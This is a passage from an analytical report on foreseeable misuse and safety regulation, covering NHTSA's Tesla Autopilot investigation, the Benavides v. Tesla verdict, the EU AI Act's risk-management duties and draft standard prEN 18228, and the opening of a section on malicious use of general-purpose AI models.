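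NHTSA, the road safety regulator, can order recalls. It had closed its own inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. In August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents, it opened another investigation, PE21-020. It upgraded this to a deeper investigation, EA22-002, in June 2022.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

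The investigation ended in April 2024 with a short closing document, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023 and set aside 489. In many of these, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully on. A longer account, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), shows that 131 had too little data to judge and that 75 involved Full Self-Driving Beta, a more ambitious Tesla system. The remaining 467 fell into three groups. The last column of the table applies the terms of ISO 21448, which NHTSA did not use.

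| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Kind of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | 13 | Indirect (inattention) |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the lane | 145 | 0 | Direct (use in unsuitable conditions) |
| The driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 | 0 | Mistake about which features were on |

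NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver "played an apparent role". These 13 crashes, all in the first group, killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators estimated how long the hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, enough time for a car at 70 mph to travel about 156 metres, and for less than two seconds in only eight. For 135 crashes, investigators also established what the driver did. In 82% of these, the driver braked in the last second before impact or not at all.

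One of the fatal crashes closely resembles the Williston crash. In July 2023 a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the trailer in time. This kind of accident was readily predictable by 2023, because the NTSB had described it in 2017.

The 111 crashes in the last group have a different cause. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's input. Many of these drivers may have been trying to use the system properly. Analyzing unsafe control actions is a good way to find this sort of confusion.

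### The "critical safety gap"

NHTSA argued that a Level 2 system relies on the driver to notice when the car is about to do something wrong, so the maker should include controls that keep the driver engaged, and these should be stronger the more the system does by itself. Autopilot did a lot by itself, was easy to switch on and worked on many kinds of road. In NHTSA's view, this made drivers overconfident, and the checks on their engagement were too weak to correct it. NHTSA said the resulting "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

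NHTSA found the car defective because Tesla could predict that many drivers would not watch the road, though nobody disputed that they should have. ISO 21448 takes the same approach.

According to NHTSA, the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement but still reacted late or not at all. This is the best evidence that the checks were weak. A driver can pass a steering-wheel sensor check with one hand while reading a phone.

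Investigators also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". The other systems they tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane centring automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which discourages drivers from steering and helps to explain the 111 crashes. NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" too, because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors use words like "assist".

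The comparison is persuasive about design, but it rests on specifications and test drives. NHTSA did not publish crash rates showing that drivers of the other systems paid more attention or crashed less.

### Crash counts without mileage

NHTSA's count of 467 crashes does not give a crash rate, because the agency did not report how many miles were driven on Autopilot. Over one billion miles, 467 crashes would be one every 2.1 million miles, and over ten billion it would be one every 21 million. NHTSA also did not know the true number of crashes. Tesla learns of crashes mainly through the car's mobile connection, and largely only when an airbag or a similar device has deployed. Only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021 involved an airbag deployment.

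This also affects the safety figures that Tesla publishes, which are typically in miles driven per crash of that kind. If the 18% held for Teslas, 18 crashes in Tesla's figures would correspond to about 100 in police records. Comparing Tesla's rate with the rate of all police-reported crashes in other cars would then make Tesla look more than five times safer than it is. Autopilot is also meant for motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so the comparison would be unequal even if both rates counted the same kind of crash.

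Other carmakers mostly wait for customers to report crashes, so they probably hear of fewer. Part of Tesla's long list of crashes may therefore reflect better reporting. NHTSA considered this but said that Tesla's data connection does not fully account for the difference. It said it had also relied on the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard was visible.

Those circumstances show that attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes and that Autopilot's checks did not keep these drivers attentive. They can't show that Autopilot made anyone inattentive, because people also hit visible objects in ordinary cars. They also can't show whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it contributes to, because crash records don't include the crashes that were avoided.

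### Recall 23V-838

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with any version of Autopilot. Tesla told NHTSA that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA presented this as agreement with its own analysis. According to Electrek (2024), Tesla said in the same filing that it did not accept NHTSA's findings, but agreed to add warnings.

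The remedy was a software update sent over the internet. The recall report, which Teslarati quotes, lists more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way of switching Autosteer on and off, and extra checks on the driver when Autosteer is used off controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. A driver who repeatedly fails to stay attentive temporarily loses access to Autosteer.

Most of these measures are warnings, but the suspension takes the feature away whether or not the driver heeds the alerts. Tesla could have prevented Autosteer from working on unsuitable roads, as the NTSB had advised in 2017, but it chose to monitor drivers more closely there. Limiting where the system works would come first in the order of measures that ISO and IEC prescribe for products in general.

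On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the update. It notes that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. A measure that drivers can switch off does little to restrain those who most need it. Tesla had meanwhile released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

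The agency also tested updated cars. With the camera inside the car covered, its engineers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The result is narrow because most drivers leave the camera uncovered, but it suggests that the new warnings added little for drivers who block the camera or whose camera does not have a clear view of them.

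The 20 crashes are harder to interpret. The monthly count appears to fall steeply, from about 18 in the last year that NHTSA reviewed before the recall (216 crashes across the three groups) to between four and five in the four and a half months after it. However, the 20 include only the crashes that NHTSA had identified when it opened the query, and reports arrive late. Many cars also received the update weeks after the filing, and mileage figures are again missing.

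By the end of 2025 the update had reached 2,007,492 vehicles, nearly 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a visit to a garage reach that share, but the figure measures only how many cars have the software. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on RQ24009, so the query is probably still open.

### Benavides v. Tesla

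While NHTSA was investigating, a lawsuit over a single crash was heading for a jury trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

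The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the facts. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn him about any of them or apply the emergency brakes.

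According to the order, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he had owned the car, in which Autopilot became unavailable because he had ignored its alerts. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla had recorded all this, but had neither trained him nor significantly restricted his use of the feature.

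McGee's record covers only one driver, but it illustrates the limits of warnings. He received them, with roughly one strikeout every four days, and learned how to clear them. A lockout that lasts until the driver next parks is formally a design measure, but it was so easy to undo that it worked like another warning. The suspension that Tesla added in the 2023 recall targets this behaviour.

Tesla's defence began with the driver's duty to supervise the car, which McGee admitted he had known about. He had also known that the car would not stop at stop signs. An owner had to enable Autosteer while parked before using it, and each time it came on, the screen displayed an instruction to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake.

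Autopilot would not brake because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit on that road. Tesla said in a statement carried by WYSU (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and was the fault of a distracted driver who was speeding and overriding the system. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed, if he had looked up.

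Tesla also had an argument about causation, since people drop phones in every make of car and drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot. Expert witnesses for the plaintiffs also accepted that switching Autopilot off on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating.

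The plaintiffs answered that McGee had reached for the phone because he trusted the car. He testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked vehicle, though he knew it would not stop for signs. His testimony is an example of the gap NHTSA described between what drivers expect of the system and what it can do. The plaintiffs also cited a video in which Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

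In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She let the jury hear the claims about design and warnings, and allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and increase its profit (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

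In August the jury held Tesla liable for predictable misuse, even though it assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee, the driver, and 33% to Tesla. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla was to pay compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

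Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Benavides was the first such trial in which the victim was not in the Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That probably weakened Tesla's argument that the driver was responsible, since the two people beside the Tahoe had not misused Autopilot and no dashboard warning could have reached them.

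### The appeal

Tesla (2025) asked the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and that the jury should not have heard about Elon Musk's statements or about dissimilar accidents. Bloom refused in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

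Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) contains the most detailed argument about design. It addresses three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a geofence to stop Autopilot from working outside suitable areas, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber argues that none of these was standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and that under Florida law a product is judged by what was known at the time. It also argues that nobody needs to be warned that distracted driving is dangerous.

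The point about custom is weaker for the first two features than for the third. The NTSB had recommended both kinds of measure to Tesla in 2017, and General Motors began selling a Cadillac with both that same year. It is not certain that either would have saved Benavides Leon. With a geofence, McGee would have had to steer, which might have kept his eyes on the road. A camera could have detected that he was looking down, but another alert might have worked no better than the earlier ones unless the car also locked him out of Autopilot for longer.

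Of the three, only braking for a parked car off the road could have acted in the last seconds, and it is also the hardest to get right. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that a car that brakes for more kinds of hazard will also brake more often for hazards that aren't there, and the driver behind may run into it. One of the plaintiffs' own experts had never firmly concluded that the existing emergency brakes should have engaged.

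Other briefs focused on the damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, given that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked for judgment in Tesla's favour or a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Failing that, the three states want the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

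## The EU AI Act and its draft risk standard, 2021 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires some providers to analyse foreseeable misuse before they put a system on the market, whereas the jury in the Benavides case judged Tesla's design six years after the crash. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The risk management duty in Article 9 of the Act applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems, however easy other systems are to misuse. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an independent body's approval. This group includes many medical devices. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the supply of water.

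The Act follows the pattern of EU product law, in which lawmakers set the basic requirements and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of slides by its officials, places the Act in the same family as the laws on machinery, toys and medical devices. The officials also note that the Act defines risk as Guide 51 does. Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, found the procedure in the Commission's proposal very similar to Guide 51's, although the proposal does not cite it. The harms differ from those in Guide 51, since Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

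### Intended purpose and misuse

Article 3(12) of the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The instructions, the technical documentation, and any promotional or sales material and statements count as evidence of that use. If a brochure shows a hospital using a triage tool on children, the intended purpose includes use on children, even if the manual mentions only adults. ISO/IEC also counted publicity in 1990 but had dropped it by 1999.

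Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Guide 51 mentions only human behaviour. The reference to other systems covers cases in which nobody does anything unusual. For example, a clinic might connect a triage tool built for typed notes to a program that transcribes speech. If the transcripts drop the word "not", the tool receives input its provider never intended it to handle.

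These words are likely to matter more as AI agents begin to operate other software without a person in between. An agent might send thousands of requests a night to a system designed for one clinician at a time. Providers will find such misuse harder to predict than a child's behaviour on a chair, because people have far less experience of how agents behave.

The definition of foreseeable misuse largely repeats the word "foreseeable", so it gives providers little guidance on how far ahead to look. The European Commission's *Recital 65* comes closer to Guide 51 with the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". (A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law but creates no duties of its own.) Schuett suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the greater a risk's possible impact, the more effort the provider should put into foreseeing it. He would also count a risk as known if the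 provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for instance from a public incident database.

### The four steps of Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text as amended to July 2026, describes risk management as a continuous process with four steps:

| Step | What the provider must do | What the step covers |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Use in line with the intended purpose |
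| (b) | Estimate and evaluate risks | The intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| (c) | Evaluate other risks | Whatever the data gathered after sale bring to light |
| (d) | Adopt appropriate and targeted measures | The risks identified under (a) |

The provider repeats the steps throughout the system's life. Schuett considers two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before release. He concludes that the provider has to stop if no measure can reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level.

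Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. This means a provider does not have to answer for everything its customers do. The limit probably excludes little foreseeable misuse, though, because a provider that can predict a misuse can usually at least warn against it.

Article 9(5) lists three kinds of measure, which the Commission's officials label safety by design, protective measures and information for safety. Schuett likewise compares them to the three-step method in Guide 51. But according to *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, Article 9 sets no priority among measures. The wording supports a partial ranking. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and apply controls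 to those it cannot eliminate, but nothing in the paragraph expressly makes information the last resort.

### Does the Act require measures against misuse?

Read literally, step (b) requires the provider to evaluate the risks of misuse, but step (d) requires measures only against the risks found under (a), which concern the intended purpose. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool that ranks applications to help recruiters decide which to read first might predict that busy recruiters will reject everyone below the top twenty without reading their applications. On the literal reading, the provider must work out how many good applicants would be rejected this way and how serious that would be, but may then leave the tool as it is.

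The history of the text probably explains the mismatch. In the 2021 proposal, step (a) covered all known and foreseeable risks of the system. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, wanted to delete step (b), including its reference to misuse. It also wanted to tie step (a) to the intended purpose, which Schuett thought was apparently a consequence of that deletion. The final text ties step (a) to the intended purpose but keeps step (b), so the negotiators may have combined two versions without fully reconciling them.

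A provider could use the same history to defend the narrow reading. The proposal required residual risk to be acceptable both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. The Council suggested deleting the references to intended use and misuse, and the final Article 9(5) omits them. Perhaps lawmakers did not mean to require measures against misuse. But the deletion can also support the opposite conclusion, because the paragraph now requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable, without limiting this to particular uses.

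Most of the surrounding text supports the wider reading. Under Article 9(5), design has to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", and paragraph 2 includes step (b). Recital 65 is more explicit, stating that the provider should implement mitigation measures in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A court can use the recital to interpret step (d), but not to replace its words.

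Legal scholars give the wider reading some support but don't settle the matter. Schuett expected providers to identify foreseeable misuses at the outset and repeat the process until every risk was acceptable, but he wrote before step (d) took its final form. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), providers must assess and evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and this duty partly makes up for gaps in the Act's cybersecurity rules. It would make up for very little if providers didn't then have to take measures against those risks. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turned Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for providers of recruitment tools, and the questions also cover the misuse scenarios that the provider foresees.

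The wider reading fits the article as a whole better, because evaluating a risk has little point if the evaluation cannot lead to any action. However, a provider could reasonably rely on the wording of step (d) in its defence, and courts are unlikely to rule on that wording before the duties begin to apply.

The dispute is mainly about whether the provider must consider designing against misuse. Even on the narrow reading, other articles require the provider to warn about misuse and to provide for human oversight, but Guide 51 ranks warnings last because people ignore them. Under Recital 65, dealing with foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" of the system, although the recital encourages providers to consider it. This weakens the case for design measures in one respect, because further training is often the nearest thing to an inherently safer design for a system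 that learns. On the wider reading, a provider would still have to consider other changes, such as a screen that makes the recruiter open an application before rejecting it.

### Testing, warnings, oversight and monitoring

A provider must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. These must suit the intended purpose, so a system could pass based on its results with users who follow the manual. But the tests must also help the provider choose its risk management measures. If those include measures against misuse, the provider will need to test with people who are tired, hurried or inclined to skip steps.

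Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to risks. The warning goes to the deployer, whose managers may not pass it on to the staff who use the system. Article 9 directs the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have, and to offer training where appropriate.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and that their oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

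Human oversight is an awkward remedy for misuse because careless oversight is one of the most predictable misuses. Tesla relied on drivers to supervise Autopilot, and many didn't. A provider that relies on a person to catch errors therefore has to analyse how that person will behave after the system has made almost no errors for several months.

After sale, the provider must collect data on how the system performs and use the results in step (c). Schuett notes that this covers even unforeseeable misuse once the data show that it happens. Under such a rule, the provider would have to evaluate a record like George McGee's 23 strikeouts, though the Act leaves most car safety to separate laws.

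Article 9(9) also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but only "in view of its intended purpose". Guide 51 is stricter because it covers vulnerable people who use a product whether or not the supplier intended them to.

### The draft standard, prEN 18228

If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard meant for Article 9 is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released as a draft in May 2026.

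Schuett had expected the European standard to resemble the existing international standards on managing AI and its risks. In 2024, Commission officials found that two of these, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, did not fit the Act because they used a different concept of risk, focused on organisations more than products, and offered guidance where the Act needed requirements. CEN-CENELEC returned to a product-safety approach, and the draft expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself. If a bank's recruitment tool discriminates, for example, the draft covers the risk to applicants but not the bank's risk of a lawsuit.

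Clause 6.2.2, on misuse, comes directly after the clause on intended purpose and before hazard identification, an order ISO/IEC have used since 1999. CEN-CENELEC adopt the Act's definition of misuse and add two notes. The first is that foreseeable behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users", which is closer to Guide 51 than Article 9(9) is. The second is that misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", as in the medical standard ISO 14971.

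The second note puts use errors and deliberate shortcuts in the same analysis. ISO 21448, by contrast, excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use of a car. The definition and notes in prEN 18228 also contain no condition that the user act lawfully or in good faith, though CEN and CENELEC proposed one in their 2021 paper on use conditions.

A separate CEN-CENELEC draft, *Artificial intelligence*, covers cybersecurity, including attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how a system works. Its results can be used in the general risk process. An employee who uses a valid password to sabotage a system is not an outsider, so a provider would probably have to treat the sabotage as misuse.

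An annex to prEN 18228 explains the chain from hazard to risk scenario to hazardous situation to harm. A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, repeats several of the definitions. Hazard and hazardous situation mean the same as in Guide 51. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, but damage to property or the environment counts only if it can lead to injury or such interference.

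The risk scenario appears to be the course of events that leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation, and it often includes the misuse. In the recruitment tool, the hazard might be a score that is too low for people with gaps in their careers. The scenario is that a recruiter rejects low-scoring applications without reading them. The hazardous situation arises when a parent returning to work applies, and the harm is discrimination. Setting out the scenario separately helps the provider see that it could correct the score or change what the recruiter can do with it.

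The draft also contains a clause on the hierarchy of risk control. A few months before the draft came out, VDE gave the standard's order as safe design, then protective measures, then information and training. This would fill the gap that Article 9(5) leaves.

CEN-CENELEC require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but do not set acceptable levels themselves. The Commission does not provide a way to work out these levels either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in any official document from the Act's impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines.

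Leaving the levels of acceptable risk open is reasonable because the same standard has to cover exam marking, border control and water treatment, and no single figure would suit them all. Infringements of rights are also particularly hard to express as a number. But this lets a company that wants to sell a system choose the threshold the system must meet. Schuett argued that the Act's purpose limits this choice, so that acceptable risk is not merely whatever the provider is willing to accept, and he called for further guidance. To address the problem, CEN-CENELEC provides a process for setting and updating the risk criteria, with annexes on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind the criteria. An authority could check whether a provider had justified its figure, but would have no official figure to compare it with.

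The standard was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The public comment period ran until 30 July in Denmark and, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), until 11 November in Germany. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports a decision of October 2025 that shortens the process by letting CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without a final formal vote if the vote at the comment stage is positive.

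### Broad marketing and the draft guidelines

Because a system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose, providers have a motive to define that purpose narrowly. A company could sell a general office assistant, write "not for recruitment" in its terms of service, and treat any use by recruiters as misuse. Because misuse doesn't make a system high-risk, the company would then have no duty under Article 9 to analyse the misuse it had named.

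The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of this loophole. The Commission confirms that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. But if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. For example, a provider that published a video of the office assistant sorting CVs could not rely on the words "not for recruitment" in its terms.

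The Commission would infer a provider's intention partly from what a system can do and which uses the provider has failed to rule out. This goes beyond a plain reading of Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified. The inference seems reasonable when a company profits from a use it disclaims, but a provider could contest it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

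A provider can still keep a common use outside the intended purpose by excluding it clearly and concretely in all its materials. Responsibility may then pass to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the duties of a provider, and it would then have to analyse a model that somebody else built. Punzi and colleagues similarly warn that firms building recruitment tools on another company's general-purpose model may not be able to obtain the technical information they need to show compliance.

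The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. The Commission may have since adopted a final version, which could differ on these points.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the American law firm Orrick gives the new dates. The rules for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market come under the rules only if their design changes substantially, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

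The delay was meant partly to have standards ready before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). If prEN 18228 appears on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months to apply it, minus the time the Commission takes to cite it. The Omnibus also cut the number of the Act's duties that apply to AI in machinery.

The new law goes further than Article 9 in one area. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems designed to make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for this if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider that neglects this kind of foreseeable misuse may therefore be selling a prohibited product, whether or not the system is high-risk.

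### An invented example: a controller at a water utility

The company, the product and all the figures in this example are invented. The company sells an AI controller that sets the chlorine dose and runs the pumps at a water treatment works. The controller's instructions require an operator to check every large change of dose, restrict its use to the works for which the company configured it, and forbid other software from giving it commands.

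The controller is probably high-risk. Annex III covers safety components in the water supply. The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component", but AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger people's health, as Orrick explains. A program that only saved electricity would probably not qualify.

The company's analysts find two hazards of normal operation and three misuses:

| What happens | Hazard | Hazardous situation | Harm |
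|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation: after a storm the river is dirtier than anything in the training data, and the controller adds too little chlorine | Germs that survive treatment | Households drink the water | People fall ill |
| Normal operation: the controller stops a pump abruptly to save electricity | A surge of pressure | The surge reaches an old pipe under a street | Property: the pipe bursts and floods cellars |
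| Misuse: an operator approves dose changes unread while a faulty sensor reports too little chlorine | Too much chlorine | Overdosed water reaches homes | People suffer vomiting and sore throats |
| Misuse: the utility knowingly runs the controller at a second works with weaker pipes | Pressure too high for the pipes | The pipes carry it beneath a factory | Property: a leak ruins machinery |
| Misuse: an AI agent that buys electricity makes the controller delay emptying a tank | Chlorinated waste water | The tank overflows into a stream | Environment: fish die |

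The operator may not have decided to misuse anything, but the managers deliberately moved the controller to a second works, perhaps to avoid paying for another controller. The draft standard's note on intentional and unintentional misuse covers both cases. The electricity agent fits the Act's wording on interaction with other AI systems. Applying guidewords to the operator's tasks would miss the agent, because the operator does nothing in that case. A control diagram would show the agent as an extra arrow leading to the controller.

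Suppose that the sensor fails in a way that could cause an overdose twice a year, and that the operator approves one change in ten without reading it. If the two are independent, an overdose would reach homes about once in five years. A bolder warning that halved the unread approvals would reduce this to once in ten years, whereas a second sensor that caught 19 faults out of 20 would reduce it to once in 100 years.

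If the company has decided that once in 50 years is acceptable, the second sensor is enough, but the warning alone is not. A competitor that settled on once in eight years could sell the same controller with only the warning. The competitor would have to justify that figure, but prEN 18228 would not set a limit.

The dispute over step (d) matters little for the sensor, because the same fault could mislead an attentive operator, so the company has to deal with it as a risk of normal operation. The dispute matters more for the second works, where the danger comes entirely from misuse. The narrow reading would allow the company to warn against the practice and leave the design unchanged, while the wider reading would also require it to consider a technical limit, such as a controller that won't start on a pipe network it doesn't recognise.

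The dead fish would be a harm under Guide 51, but the draft standard counts them only if the spill can also injure people or interfere with their rights, for example because a village downstream drinks from the stream. The company would still do well to analyse the overflow, since the next one might happen where people swim.

CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging would require the controller to record events automatically, partly to support monitoring after sale. After a year, the company finds from the logs that three of its 40 customers run the controller at a second works. It has to evaluate this use under step (c) even if its analysts never thought of it, and it could hardly call a fourth case unforeseeable.

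## Deliberate misuse of general-purpose models, 2018 to 2026

The water controller had one purpose, so its supplier could list the people who work with it and what each of them might do wrong. People use a single large language model for many purposes, such as drafting letters, writing software and studying chemistry, and a few of them want to hurt someone.

A malicious user also adapts. Most drivers don't plan ways to defeat a camera that monitors their eyes, but a fraudster who meets a refusal will try again, switch to another model or ask other fraudsters what worked. In a hypothetical case where a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance drops to about 5%, though the person may open another account.

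### Malicious use as a category

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on threats to digital, physical and political security. They expected AI to make some new attacks possible and to make familiar ones cheaper, so that more people could carry them out. They also urged AI researchers to borrow practices from computer security, such as red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The report was mostly forecasting, because the language models of early 2018 could not write a convincing page.

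The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images. These cases are well documented, but nobody has good data on how common they are. AI companies have also found criminals and state-associated groups using their models in cyber operations. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

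Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of human control over a system. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, need neither a villain nor a fault. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale risks from the most capable models, and these can include malicious use.)

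This scheme has no separate category for most of what ISO and IEC mean by reasonably foreseeable misuse. Someone who takes a wrong medicine dose from a chatbot without checking it means no more harm than someone who stands on a chair. The case might count as a malfunction, because the answer was wrong, or as a systemic risk, because people rely on AI too much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social phenomena such as addiction to AI. It also uses "misuse" only for intentional acts. An analyst who moves from product safety to AI safety therefore has to check which meaning a document uses, or the analysis may leave out the careless majority of users.

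### Building a threat profile

The fullest public guidance on finding malicious uses is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a second draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The practices it recommends are voluntary. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and does not appear to have published a final version.

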